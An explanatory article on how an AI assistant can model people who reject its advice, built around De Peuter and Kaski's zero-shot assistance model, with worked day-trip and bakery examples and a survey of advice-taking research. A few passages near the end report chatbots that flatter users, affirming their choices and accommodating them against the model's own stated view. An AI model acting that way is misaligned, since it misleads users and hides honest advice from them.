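# How an AI assistant can model a person who rejects good advice

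## What an assistant sees when a person turns down good advice

In AI-advised decision-making, an AI system, the assistant, recommends actions and a person decides whether to take them. At first the assistant doesn't know exactly what the person wants or how they reason, so it has to infer both from their choices. Refusals are among the hardest choices to interpret, because people sometimes turn down recommendations that would have served their own goals. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) named the approach and introduced its main mathematical model. The approach uses tools from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how a system can choose actions to collect reward over time, and from psychological research on errors in human judgement.

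One of the paper's two test problems is planning a day trip. A person chooses from a list of 100 sites to visit in a day of at most twelve hours. Each site has a location, a visiting time, an admission price and a few topics, and software works out the quickest route through the sites picked so far. Suppose the person loves art, and the assistant recommends an art museum 600 metres off their current route. The detour would take about a quarter of an hour on foot, and they would enjoy the museum more than anything else left on the list. They turn it down because they habitually do not consider any addition more than 500 metres from their current route. De Peuter and Kaski call this an anchoring bias, a resistance to large changes in a design, and describe it as typical of human designers.

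### The exchange, step by step

Each round of the planning goes like this:

1. The assistant looks at the current trip and recommends one change, in effect asking "have you considered adding the museum?"
2. The person weighs the recommendation against their own ideas and acts. They may add the museum, add or remove some other site, or leave the trip alone.
3. The software recomputes the route.
4. The assistant sees which action the person took and what the trip now looks like, revises its estimates of the person, and recommends again.

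The trip planner's assistant sees only the person's behaviour. It never learns the person's reason for refusing, and it gets no score for how much the person likes the new trip. Some related models give the assistant more information. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant learns after every round how much reward the joint choice produced.

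Researchers describe the person's side of this as a Markov decision process, a standard way of describing a problem that takes several decisions in a row. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the set of sites chosen so far. With 100 sites, there are more than 10³⁰ possible states. An *action* is a move open to the person, here adding or removing one site. A transition rule gives the next state, or the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that this rule depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so a complete description of how somebody plans day trips would be a policy.

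The *reward function* describes in numbers what the person wants. In the day trip, the person's interest in a site is the share of its topics that they care about. The value of a whole trip is based on the time spent at each site, weighted by that interest. The total is divided by the twelve hours available, then multiplied by a factor that falls from one towards zero as the cost of the tickets rises above what the person is willing to pay. If the museum takes an hour and the person cares about all its topics, adding it raises the value of the trip by 60/720, or about 0.083, as long as the ticket stays well within budget. The gain would be about 0.042 for a person who cares about only half of the topics. The reward for each action is the change in trip value that it causes, so the rewards add up to the value of the finished trip. The parameters ω are the facts that differ between people,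 namely their favourite topics and their tolerance for high prices. The person acts on these facts but cannot describe them accurately.

Immediate reward is a poor guide when one choice limits the next. A four-hour boat tour may add more to the trip than the museum does and still be the worse choice, because it uses up hours that could have gone to several better sites. The *Q-value* of an action accounts for this by measuring the total future reward the person can expect from taking the action now and choosing well afterwards. The person with the 500-metre habit also compares options by something like their Q-values, but only over a shortened list of actions that leaves out the museum. The parameters θ describe such biases.

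The assistant has a decision problem of its own, laid over the person's. Its states are the same trips, but its actions are recommendations, and a recommendation changes the trip only through what the person does with it. Write *s* for the current trip, *a′* for the recommendation and *a* for the person's action. In the model of De Peuter and Kaski, the chance of arriving at a new trip *s′* is then

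$$\mathcal{T}_{\omega,\theta}(s' \mid s, a') = \sum_{a} \hat{\pi}(a \mid s, a'; \theta, \omega)\, T(s' \mid s, a)$$

Here *T* is the transition rule, which the assistant knows. The response model π̂ gives the probability of each action the person might take after hearing *a′*, given their wants and biases. The sum runs over all these actions. For a person with the 500-metre habit, the chance of adding the museum under π̂ is at or near zero, so repeating the recommendation achieves little or nothing.

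Since ω and θ are unknown, the assistant assigns probabilities to their possible values. Its starting probabilities are the *prior*, and its probabilities after seeing some of the person's choices are the *posterior*. In their simulations, De Peuter and Kaski gave each topic a 30 per cent chance of interesting the person and the 500-metre habit a 50 per cent chance of being present. In a made-up example, the museum has one topic, art, and a person with the habit always refuses it. A person without the habit refuses it one time in ten if they like art and nine times in ten if they do not. After a single refusal, the probability of the habit rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the probability that the person likes art falls from 30 to 20 per cent. Our art lover does like art, so the second change makes the assistant's estimate less accurate.

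Suppose that in the next round the person accepts a small art gallery on their route, which art lovers accept nine times in ten and others one time in ten. The probability that the person likes art rises to 69 per cent. The probability of the habit also rises, to 79 per cent, although the habit has no bearing on a gallery on the route. Once the assistant has reason to think the person likes art, dislike of art becomes a less likely explanation for the museum refusal, and the habit becomes a more likely one.

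### What makes the advice good, and what a refusal may mean

The standard for advice is the person's own reward function. In De Peuter and Kaski's formulation, the assistant aims to maximise the person's reward as measured by ω, regardless of what most visitors enjoy or what a tourist board would like them to see. This standard is attractive but hard to apply, because the assistant has no direct access to ω. It can't tell for certain that the museum is a good recommendation, so if the person declines, it can only assign a probability to their having turned down good advice.

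The museum may have been bad advice. The assistant assumed the person loved art, but they would rather see old trams.

Or the person may know something that the assistant does not, such as that the museum is closed for repairs that day. The model does not allow for this, because it assumes that the assistant knows every available action and its effects and is ignorant only of ω and θ. An assistant built on that assumption will interpret the refusal as a dislike of art or an unwillingness to consider distant sites, and either conclusion may make its later recommendations worse, even though the person acted reasonably.

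If neither of these holds, the person has refused advice that would have helped them, and the cause is a bias. De Peuter and Kaski use that word broadly, to include limits on reasoning, a mistaken picture of the problem, and gaps in knowledge. They cite experiments in which people refused advice that was in their interest because they misunderstood the problem. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), a later paper from the same group, adds memory decay as a possible cause. It models people who choose sensibly given what they remember, like someone who looks for a misplaced phone in the wrong places because they have forgotten where they left it. The search looks irrational to an observer but is reasonable given the faulty memory.

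*Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) models the effort of judging a proposal. A person may reject a sweeping rewrite of a computer program because it would take too long to check, even if it may be an improvement, yet accept a smaller patch. In the paper's model, the further a proposal is from the current state, the more gain it must offer before the person is more likely to accept it than refuse it. This is less strict than the 500-metre habit, since the person could still accept a museum 600 metres away if it were good enough. It is also less clear that this behaviour should be called a bias. A person who turns down what they cannot check loses reward as measured by ω, but refusing unchecked proposals may be a sensible rule.

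### Why advise when the assistant could act

An assistant with access to the trip planner could add the museum itself instead of recommending it. De Peuter and Kaski treat this kind of automation as the main alternative to advice, but they prefer advice for two reasons. Considering a recommendation takes the person little effort and may help them a lot. The person also stays in control and can reject a harmful recommendation, which the paper calls a minimum requirement wherever safety is a concern.

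An assistant can also take more risks when the person has the final say. Suppose the museum would add 0.08 to the trip's value for a person who likes art and subtract 0.05 for anyone else, because the ticket breaks their budget. If the assistant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the person likes art, adding the museum outright loses 0.011 on average, so a careful automating system would leave it out. Recommending the museum gains 0.024 on average, if the person accepts when they like art and refuses when they do not. Both assistants have the same information, but the advising one can act on a weaker guess because the person can reject its mistakes. This is why, as De Peuter and Kaski put it, an automating policy that is unsure of the reward must be more averse to risk.

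The argument depends heavily on that proviso. De Peuter and Kaski concede that some biases could lead a person to accept bad advice, and the person is then unprotected unless the assistant's model includes those biases. Advice also fails when a person's habit makes them reject a good recommendation. They therefore built a second version of their assistant that can both recommend and act. It can add the museum to the route itself, despite the person's 500-metre habit, but the person cannot stop it from making a bad change. If the museum was closed, overriding the refusal would be a mistake.

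People can still correct an assistant that acts rather than advises, but only after it has acted. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. It places and breaks blocks itself, without being told what the finished house should look like. When it builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, it infers the right height and removes the rest. The correction gives the assistant much the same evidence as a refusal would, but the person has to undo something to provide it, which is easy with a Minecraft block and would be harder with a non-refundable ticket.

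### Where the setting comes from

Formal models of an assistant that does not know the goal go back to *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014). In this model the person picks a goal from a finite set, such as a folder to reach on a computer, and the assistant sees every action but not the goal. It keeps a posterior over the goals and tries to maximise the person's reward. In one version the person always accepts help that suits their goal, so a refusal can only mean that the assistant guessed the goal wrong. If the assistant always offers the help most likely to suit, each refusal at least halves the total probability of the goals still possible, and with 100 equally likely goals it can meet at most six refusals. The same rule fails for our day-tripper, because after one refusal of the museum the assistant would permanently rule out "likes art". *Cooperative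 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recast assistance as a game between a human and a robot. Both score by the human's reward function, which only the human knows, so both gain when the human teaches it to the robot. The best pair of strategies in this game assumes that the two could coordinate perfectly beforehand. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the game's assumption that the human acts rationally.

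De Peuter and Kaski argue that the 2014 and 2016 models assume everything that determines the person's behaviour, including biases, is known except the reward function. This slightly overstates what Fern and colleagues assumed, since in practice they learned the person's policy over repeated tasks, starting from the assumption that people mostly choose close to the best action. Their method needs those repeated tasks, however, and the day-tripper plans this trip only once. De Peuter and Kaski instead treat the biases as unknown too, so the assistant must infer ω and θ together within a single task. They call this "zero-shot" assistance because the assistant has no earlier record of the person solving the problem. The designer must still specify in advance which biases are possible. In the day-trip example, the anchoring habit is either present or absent, and its limit is always 500 metres.

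## Why people turn down advice that would help them

Research on how people take advice suggests at least seven causes for a refusal like the day-tripper's, and a designer can start from these when deciding which biases to allow for. The person may want something other than what the assistant assumes, or know something that it does not. They may misunderstand the problem, or lack the memory or foresight to see why the advice is good. They may give their own opinion too much weight, distrust the adviser, or have had too much advice already. Each cause affects the person's later choices differently and calls for a different response.

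### Reasons that are not mistakes

A person's choices follow the clearest pattern when they reject advice because their goal differs from the one the assistant assumed. A day-tripper who prefers old trams to art will refuse the museum, the sculpture garden and the gallery next door, even if all three are close by, and will add the tram depot without prompting. The assistant should revise its estimate of the person's goal, ω, and recommend trams, because persuading them to visit the museum would make their day worse.

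Private information, meaning relevant facts that the person knows and the assistant doesn't, makes refusals less consistent. Someone who knows that the museum is shut for repairs will refuse a suggestion to go there, accept the gallery across the road, and perhaps accept the museum next month. The best response is to ask, or to give the person a way to report the fact. Even then, they may not share it. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes research on how embarrassment can stop people from disclosing the facts that would make an adviser's help worthwhile. For example, a client who hides a debt may have an excellent reason to refuse a savings plan that the adviser never learns about.

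People who hold private information do not always use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong studied people who had to combine an algorithm's prediction with facts the algorithm lacked. Participants tended to blend their own prediction with the algorithm's in fairly fixed proportions, however useful their extra facts were. This can lead people to follow an algorithm too closely or not closely enough. In an invented example, a program predicts that an ice-cream stall will sell 100 cones, but the stallholder knows that a street festival will add 50, so the best forecast is 150. The stallholder forecasts 140, because they allow for the festival but judge the weather less well than the program does. If they split the difference, they stock 120 cones and have followed the program too closely. On an ordinary day, the program correctly predicts 100 and the stallholder guesses 90, so splitting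 the difference gives 95 and they have not followed the program closely enough.

People with decisive knowledge may resist advice only slightly more than people with none, so an assistant can't use the firmness of a refusal to measure how much the person knows. If a stallholder rejects a forecast, telling them which facts the forecast already includes would help more, since they could then add only what is missing.

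Investors' private knowledge may not help them decide which advice to turn down. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* describes a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 conversations between retail investors and an AI investment adviser. The adviser recommended 4,535 portfolios, and the investors put money into about 10 per cent of them. The portfolios they bought were riskier than the ones they passed over and earned no more, so they had lower Sharpe ratios (the return above a safe investment, divided by how much the return fluctuates). If the investors had been choosing with useful private knowledge, the portfolios they bought should have done better than the rest. Their odds of buying were also 43 per cent higher when the AI's tone was positive rather than neutral.

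This is evidence against hidden forecasting skill, but it does not prove that the investors acted against their own goals. No investor cares only about the Sharpe ratio, and some people enjoy owning volatile shares in a company they like. The researchers followed the portfolios for at most two quarters. Many of the recommendations that nobody bought were probably drafts, since investors could keep asking for new versions.

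### False pictures, short memories and short plans

A person can want what the assistant thinks they want and still reject good advice because they misunderstand how to get it. For example, a saver who wants more money may refuse to switch to a cheaper fund because they underestimate compound growth and think half a percentage point in annual fees is too small to matter. If the cheaper fund grows by 5 per cent a year and theirs by 4.5 per cent, after thirty years they will have about 13 per cent less than if they had switched.

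*When Suboptimal Rules* (Elmalech et al., 2015) found that an automated adviser did not always help people most by giving optimal advice, because people often rejected it when it was counterintuitive. Somewhat worse advice that was closer to their intuition could produce better results. For example, if the best recommendation would gain ten points but only three in ten people accept it, it gains three points on average, while a recommendation worth seven points that six in ten accept gains 4.2. This reason for giving weaker advice lasts only as long as the misunderstanding does, so once a saver understands compound growth, the adviser should give the best advice.

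If someone turns down advice because of a false belief, their refusals should cluster around one kind of situation. Our saver will ignore fees on a pension, a savings account and a mortgage, whoever gives the advice, but will accept sensible recommendations about everything else.

Limited planning causes a different kind of refusal, in which the person understands each step but doesn't look far enough ahead. Suppose the day trip includes a four-hour boat tour that half interests the person. Under the trip planner's formula, with tickets well within budget, the tour adds 0.167 to the trip's value. Three 80-minute sites that fully interest them would add 0.333 in the same time, ignoring travel. But the software changes one site at a time, and removing the boat tour immediately lowers the trip's value. A person who looks only one step ahead will refuse to remove it. They may accept if the assistant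 shows them the finished trip with all three replacements.

Someone with the kind of memory decay that Zhu, Katt and Kaski modelled may refuse a good recommendation in the afternoon that they would have accepted in the morning, when the relevant fact was fresh, and then accept it after a reminder. The model shows that forgetting could cause such refusals, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

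### Giving one's own opinion too much weight

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) studied people who made an estimate, saw somebody else's, and could then revise their own. Participants typically gave their first opinion more weight than the advice. The researchers called this egocentric discounting and proposed that it happens because people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but can't see the adviser's. Discounting advice for this reason is defensible, but it makes the final estimate less accurate when the adviser is at least as good a judge.

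Psychologists measure the effect with the *weight of advice*:

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

A weight of advice of zero means that the person ignored the advice, and one means that they adopted it completely. Somebody who plans to invest £40, hears a recommendation of £80 and settles on £57.20 has a weight of advice of 0.43. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, Musso (2023) reported an average of 0.43 per round in two investment experiments at City, University of London, with 138 and 578 participants.

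Whether 0.43 is too low depends on how good the advice was. If the person's errors and the adviser's are independent and centred on zero, with variances σ²ₚ and σ²ₐ, the weight on the advice that minimises the expected squared error is σ²ₚ / (σ²ₚ + σ²ₐ). This weight is 0.5 if the two are equally accurate, and two thirds if the adviser's error variance is half the person's. A mean of 0.43 could come from everyone moving 43 per cent of the way towards the advice, or from 43 per cent of people adopting it outright while the rest ignored it. The difference matters for the day trip because a person either visits a recommended museum or doesn't.

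When a task has a correct answer, researchers can count how often people reject good advice. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets, on subjects from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake videos. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. When it was right and contradicted a person's answer, people switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of cases. When it was wrong and the person was right, they kept their answer in 80 per cent of cases.

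To check whether this happened only because the cases were hard, Berger and colleagues looked at the answers of a second person who had not seen the AI's advice. Where the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person agreed with the AI in 71 per cent of cases, about twice the rate at which people changed their own minds. Where the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second person avoided the AI's error in only 47 per cent of cases. So people held on to their first answers more than a fresh look would justify, whether those answers were right or wrong. Skill may explain part of the gap, since people who start with a wrong answer are probably weaker judges on average.

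Lancaster University's *Why don't we listen to experts?* suggests that people with expertise, in fields such as medicine and engineering, may want to trust it over any advice. But Berger and colleagues found that AI advice improved the accuracy of strong, middling and weak performers alike in the five datasets where the same people judged the same cases with and without it. Explaining the advice does not always help, as expert dermatologists who saw the AI's reasons did no better than those who saw only its recommendation.

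Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI answer independently, and that a second person decides when their answers differ. This raised accuracy in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. A second dermatologist can help settle whether a mole is cancerous, but the method is hard to apply to a day trip because a second tourist can't settle whether the first one likes art.

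Arguing can harden a first opinion further. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds, either posing as a person or identifying itself as an AI. People who thought they were talking to another person argued back more, and so came up with more reasons for what they already believed. They argued less with an acknowledged AI, apparently because they thought it could not be persuaded, so it changed their minds more. This advantage shrank when Tomaino's team told people that the AI was open to persuasion, and disappeared when people received a message they could not answer. An assistant that answers every refusal with "why not?" may therefore prompt the person to think of more reasons to reject its advice.

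Outright disagreement may change a person's opinion of the adviser rather than of the question. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan experiment in which 482 American adults chose what to do in one of three hypothetical dilemmas, such as whether to forgive a cheating partner, and rated their confidence. An AI then agreed with their reasoning or challenged it. Agreement made people more confident. Disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence, but it made them more likely to see the AI as machine-like and less interested in using it again for similar conversations. The dilemmas had no right answer, so nobody refused demonstrably good advice. Stanford University (2026) similarly reported that users of overly agreeable chatbots became more convinced that they were right and preferred those chatbots.

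The Michigan result complicates any model in which distrust causes refusal. A person who rejects a recommendation and then calls the AI cold and mechanical may think so because the AI disagreed with them.

### Distrust of the source

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to prefer a human's judgement to an algorithm's, even when the algorithm is as good or better. Lu, Qin and colleagues tested how general it is in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, a meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary (2025), people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans at the task and saw no need for the decision to reflect their personal circumstances. Otherwise, they preferred humans. Patients may therefore want a human doctor even when the AI is better at recognising skin cancer, because they feel their case is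 unique. Planning a day trip is also personal, so on this account the assistant would face some aversion even if the person thought it very capable.

People can dislike AI advisers and still follow their advice. *Неприязнь до штучного інтелекту не зменшує його впливу на людей*, a news report from the Ukrainian outlet Ракурс, describes financial experiments that researchers at City St George's, University of London, ran with more than 1,250 participants and published in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. Participants first said which kind of adviser they preferred, then made an investment decision. They received a recommendation from a randomly assigned human or AI adviser and could revise their decision, with real money at stake. Most disliked AI and preferred human advisers, but the two kinds of advice changed their investments equally.

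In the earlier City experiments, which had the same basic design, people's stated preference for a human adviser was mild on average. Musso reported a mean of 56.78 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The minority with strong preferences took more advice from the kind of adviser they preferred, but people's stated intention to take the advice was a better predictor than their preference.

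Participants were randomly assigned an adviser, so they could not avoid one they disliked. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes AI may never open the trip planner. Distrust would then affect whether people ask for advice more than what they do with it.

A field experiment at a large European savings bank suggests that the source of advice may matter more when people invest through their own bank. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) compared investment advice from an AI alone with advice on which a human banker had the final say. Customers were more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved, especially for risky investments. The experiment differs from City's in this comparison as well as in its setting, but it is still a reason not to drop distrust from the model based on the City results.

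Across the studies in the meta-analysis, people were more favourable to AI when researchers measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. At City, by contrast, people reported more dislike of AI than their behaviour suggested. A designer therefore can't correct a questionnaire score by a fixed amount.

People can also trust an adviser highly without changing their behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people to divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The 572 participants, including those who acted as advisers, knew that the money was real. People rated the AI adviser as more trustworthy than the human one by 0.92 standard deviations, and as more convincing by nearly as much.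 Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The data were about five times as likely if AI and human advice had the same effect as if their effects differed. They were only 2.4 times as likely if AI advice had no effect as if it had one, so a modest influence of the AI is still possible.

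The AI gave people little to reject, so the study does not show that they trusted it and then rejected its advice. When advisers suggested a sum, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so it is unsurprising that people donated similar amounts. The AI also affirmed what the person was doing in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for human advisers, and never challenged it outright. When the researchers asked the same model directly how to divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but in conversation it accommodated the people it was advising. High acceptance of such an adviser's suggestions would be weak evidence of how people treat advice they do not want to hear.

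Participants in Yaniv and Kleinberger's work formed opinions of advisers quickly, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. This suggests that a run of refusals starting just after a bad recommendation is a sign of real distrust, and better evidence of it than a questionnaire completed beforehand. The suitable response is to rebuild a record of reliable recommendations, or to involve a person the user trusts, as the bank did.

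### Too much advice

Fatigue should make people less responsive to both good and bad recommendations. Refusals should increase as recommendations accumulate, then fall after a break. The natural response is to recommend less often and interrupt only for changes that matter. Averages over a whole session can hide fatigue. Participants in the smaller City experiment received advice in 32 rounds, and a mean weight of 0.43 could reflect steady attention throughout, or close attention at the start and very little by the end. Detecting fatigue requires round-by-round results with the quality of the advice held constant, because acceptance would also fall if an assistant gave its best ideas first.

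### What one refusal can reveal

| Cause | Pattern of choices | Response that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Different goal | Refuses one kind of thing near or far, and picks other things unprompted | Revise the estimate of the person's goals |
| Private information | Refuses one option but accepts close substitutes, until the facts change | Ask what the assistant is missing, and do not press |
| False picture of the problem | Refuses good advice wherever it conflicts with the same mistaken belief | Correct the belief, or recommend something closer to intuition |
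| Limited memory or planning | Refuses changes that pay off only after several steps, or forgets why they help | Show the finished plan, or give a reminder |
| Overweighting one's own opinion | Moves only part of the way, or not at all, after committing to an answer | Advise before the person commits, and avoid provoking an argument |
| Distrust of the source | Refuses from one adviser what they accept from another, especially after bad advice | Build a reliable record, or involve someone the person trusts |
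| Fatigue | Refuses more as recommendations accumulate, whatever their quality | Recommend less often |

Some of these responses would do harm if the diagnosis were wrong. Advising before the person has formed an opinion may help someone who clings to first answers, but it may lead others to accept bad advice. Pressing someone who seems stubborn is a mistake if they know the museum is shut.

A single refusal is weak evidence about whether the advice was right, as a rough calculation from Berger and colleagues' figures shows. The AI contradicted the person and was right in 21 per cent of all cases, and contradicted them and was wrong in 13 per cent. Before the person reacts, a contradicting recommendation therefore has about a 62 per cent chance (21/34) of being right. People refused 66 per cent of the right recommendations and 80 per cent of the wrong ones, so after a refusal the chance is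 still 57 per cent. More than four in ten refusals were correct, and an assistant that attributed every refusal to bias would be wrong about those.

The reason for the refusal is even harder to find. The trip planner's assistant might give equal probability to three explanations, which are that the person dislikes art, the person has the 500-metre habit, or the museum is shut. If someone who dislikes art refuses the museum nine times in ten, and the other two explanations guarantee a refusal, the probabilities after one refusal are 31, 34 and 34 per cent, so the assistant has learned almost nothing about the cause. It could next recommend an art gallery across the road from the museum. An acceptance would strongly suggest that the museum is shut, but a refusal would leave dislike of art and the 500-metre habit about as hard to tell apart as before.

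## Modelling how a person responds to advice

To interpret a refusal, an assistant needs to know how likely each kind of person was to refuse. The museum example used assumed probabilities, but in practice they come from the response model, which the assistant also uses to compare recommendations. Existing response models range from one parameter to billions. A richer model can describe more of the reasons for refusing advice, but it needs more data or stronger assumptions about how people think.

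### A fixed chance of accepting

The simplest response model assumes that the person follows any recommendation with probability α, the acceptance probability, and otherwise does whatever they would have done without it. Their behaviour without advice is the fallback policy, written π_f here:

$$\hat{\pi}(a \mid s, a') = \alpha\,\mathbf{1}\{a = a'\} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_f(a \mid s)$$

The symbol **1**{*a* = *a′*} equals one if *a* is the recommended action and zero otherwise. Suppose α is 0.4 and the day-tripper would add the museum unprompted with probability 0.1. After the recommendation, they add it with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.46.

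α is usually lower than the share of recommendations that people appear to follow, since they would have made some of the same choices without the advice. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants at a car-parts retailer overrode a forecasting tool 71.24 per cent of the time. On this model, the merchants' α was at most 0.29, and it was lower if they would sometimes have chosen the tool's figure themselves.

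An advantage of the formula is that it requires no assumption about why people deviate. If an assistant can't tell distrust from private information, both look like random departures from its advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also proved that the best recommendations under a fixed α remain the best if the person decides afresh at each step whether to follow, with α as the average chance. The same recommendations are also best if the assistant plans for the most damaging probability of following between α and one, because that probability is α itself.

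The result for random acceptance requires the person's decisions to be independent from one step to the next. Somebody with the 500-metre habit breaks this condition because they refuse the museum every time. The worst-case result allows for consistent behaviour, but only if the person follows advice at least a fraction α of the time in every state, and for somebody who never accepts the museum that fraction is zero. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also considered a person who departs from their usual practice in only a limited number of states. Even calculating how badly a given set of recommendations could turn out is then computationally hard, and so is approximating it closely.

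*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) uses the same formula but lets α depend on the situation, the recommendation or the history so far. In one of its simulations, α decays exponentially, a simple way to represent fatigue. *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations* (2023) describes an algorithm that learns α from how often the person follows its recommendations. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with an assistant that can also withhold advice.

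Modelling how acceptance of advice varies with the situation has proved useful in a warehouse. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe work by Sun and colleagues at the retailer Alibaba, which used software to recommend a box size for each order. The software did not account for goods that fold or compress, so packers sometimes overrode it and used a smaller box. The researchers predicted which orders had more than a 50 per cent chance of an override and changed the recommendations for those. Overrides fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent.

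If the assistant has to guess α, a low guess is safer. Dieckow and Murena simulated a person crossing a grid towards a target, and the results were worst when the assistant greatly overestimated how often the person would listen.

The main weakness of a fixed α is that the modelled person accepts bad advice as readily as good. Real people can tell the two apart at least a little. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, people switched to the AI's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The merchants' overrides raised profits on products whose sales were growing and lowered them on products in decline. A fixed α also removes the main safety argument for advising instead of acting, which is that the person will reject the assistant's mistakes.

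### The two-stage model

De Peuter and Kaski replace the constant with a probability that depends on how good the recommendation looks to the person. Their model starts from the *softmax* choice rule, which turns the value that somebody places on each option into a probability of choosing it:

$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{\beta u(a)}}{\sum_{b} p_0(b)\,e^{\beta u(b)}}$$

Here *u*(*a*) is the value of option *a* to the person, and *p*₀(*a*) is how likely they are to choose it before they consider its value, which can represent habit. The choice precision β controls how strongly value affects the choice. When β is zero, value has no effect and the person picks at random according to *p*₀. As β grows, the probability that they pick the best option approaches 1.

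This rule depends only on differences in value. If two options are equally habitual and one is better by *d*, the odds of choosing the better one are e^(βd) to one. The effect of a precision (β) of 5 therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. A model that counts a baker's profit in pence instead of pounds needs a β one hundredth as large to predict the same behaviour.

De Peuter and Kaski give several reasons for using softmax. It has repeatedly worked well as a model of human choices. Theorists have derived it from the assumption that people choose as well as they can when processing information takes effort. It is also a standard way to write policies in reinforcement learning, so existing software can use it.

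In the first stage, the person thinks of the best action they can. They pick action *a* with the softmax probability *p*₁(*a*), using their own Q-values, written Q̂, as the values and β₁ as the precision. In the second stage, they compare that pick with the recommendation *a′* and switch to it with probability

$$p(a \to a') = \frac{e^{\beta_2(\hat{Q}(a') - \hat{Q}(a))}}{1 + e^{\beta_2(\hat{Q}(a') - \hat{Q}(a))}}$$

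This is the logistic function, which is the softmax rule for a choice between two options. The person switches half the time when the recommendation looks as good as their own pick, and the better it looks by comparison, the more likely they are to switch.

The full response model combines the stages. The person ends up with some other action *a* if they picked it and did not switch. They end up with the recommended action if they picked it themselves or switched to it:

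$$\hat{\pi}(a' \mid s, a') = p_1(a') + \sum_{a \neq a'} p_1(a)\,p(a \to a')$$

In problems where the person can choose to do nothing, De Peuter and Kaski add a third step of the same form, in which the person compares the action they have settled on with doing nothing. A day-tripper may therefore prefer the museum to every other site and still not change the trip.

The first stage is a fallback policy, so the two-stage model differs from the α formula only in how the person decides whether to switch. The model has a separate precision for each stage because comparing two options is easier than finding the best of a hundred. In the day-trip simulations, β₁ ranged from 1 to 4 and β₂ was always ten times β₁.

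These settings make the simulated people much better at judging suggestions than at coming up with them. Take two sites that differ in value by 0.083, as the museum and a site of no interest might. With β₁ at 2, the person is only 1.18 times as likely to think of the better site first. With β₂ at 20, they choose it over the other 84 per cent of the time once somebody points it out, so an adviser is very useful to them. De Peuter and Kaski tuned β₁ so that the simulated people would benefit from any kind of assistance, but the large gap between the precisions particularly suits an assistant that makes suggestions. Whether real day-trippers have such a gap is an empirical question, and the answer affects how well the simulated results apply to people.

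### A baker who expects too few customers

De Peuter and Kaski's second test problem is managing stock. In each period, a person decides how much of each of three products to make before finding out how much customers want. A version with one product and one day is small enough to work through by hand.

A baker can make 0, 2, 4 or 6 boxes of croissants. Demand averages 4 boxes, with a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 2. Each box sold earns a profit of 1. Each unsold box costs 0.2 to store, and each box that a customer wanted but could not buy costs 0.5 in lost future business.

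The model assumes that people can't keep the whole range of possible demand in mind, so they plan on a single figure:

$$\hat{d} = \mu + \theta\sigma$$

Here μ is the mean, σ is the standard deviation and θ is the bias, which is positive for an optimist and negative for a pessimist. Our baker has a θ of −1 and so plans on selling 4 − 2 = 2 boxes.

If only two boxes will sell, making two earns 2.0. Making four earns the same from sales but leaves two boxes to store, which reduces the total to 1.6. Because the baker is planning for only one day, these rewards are also the Q-values. Suppose the baker intends to make two and the assistant recommends four. Switching would change the Q-value by −0.4, so with β₂ at 5 the chance of switching is e⁻² / (1 + e⁻²), or about 12 per cent. A baker who expects to sell four boxes would rate making four at 4.0 and making two at 1.0, because each of the two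 disappointed customers lowers the reward by 0.5. That baker would accept the recommendation almost every time.

With both precisions at 5 and no habits, the pessimist's full response is as follows.

| Boxes made | Value to the pessimist | Chance without advice | Chance after the advice to make four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 87% | 76% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 12% | 23% |
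| 6 | 1.2 | 2% | 0.2% |

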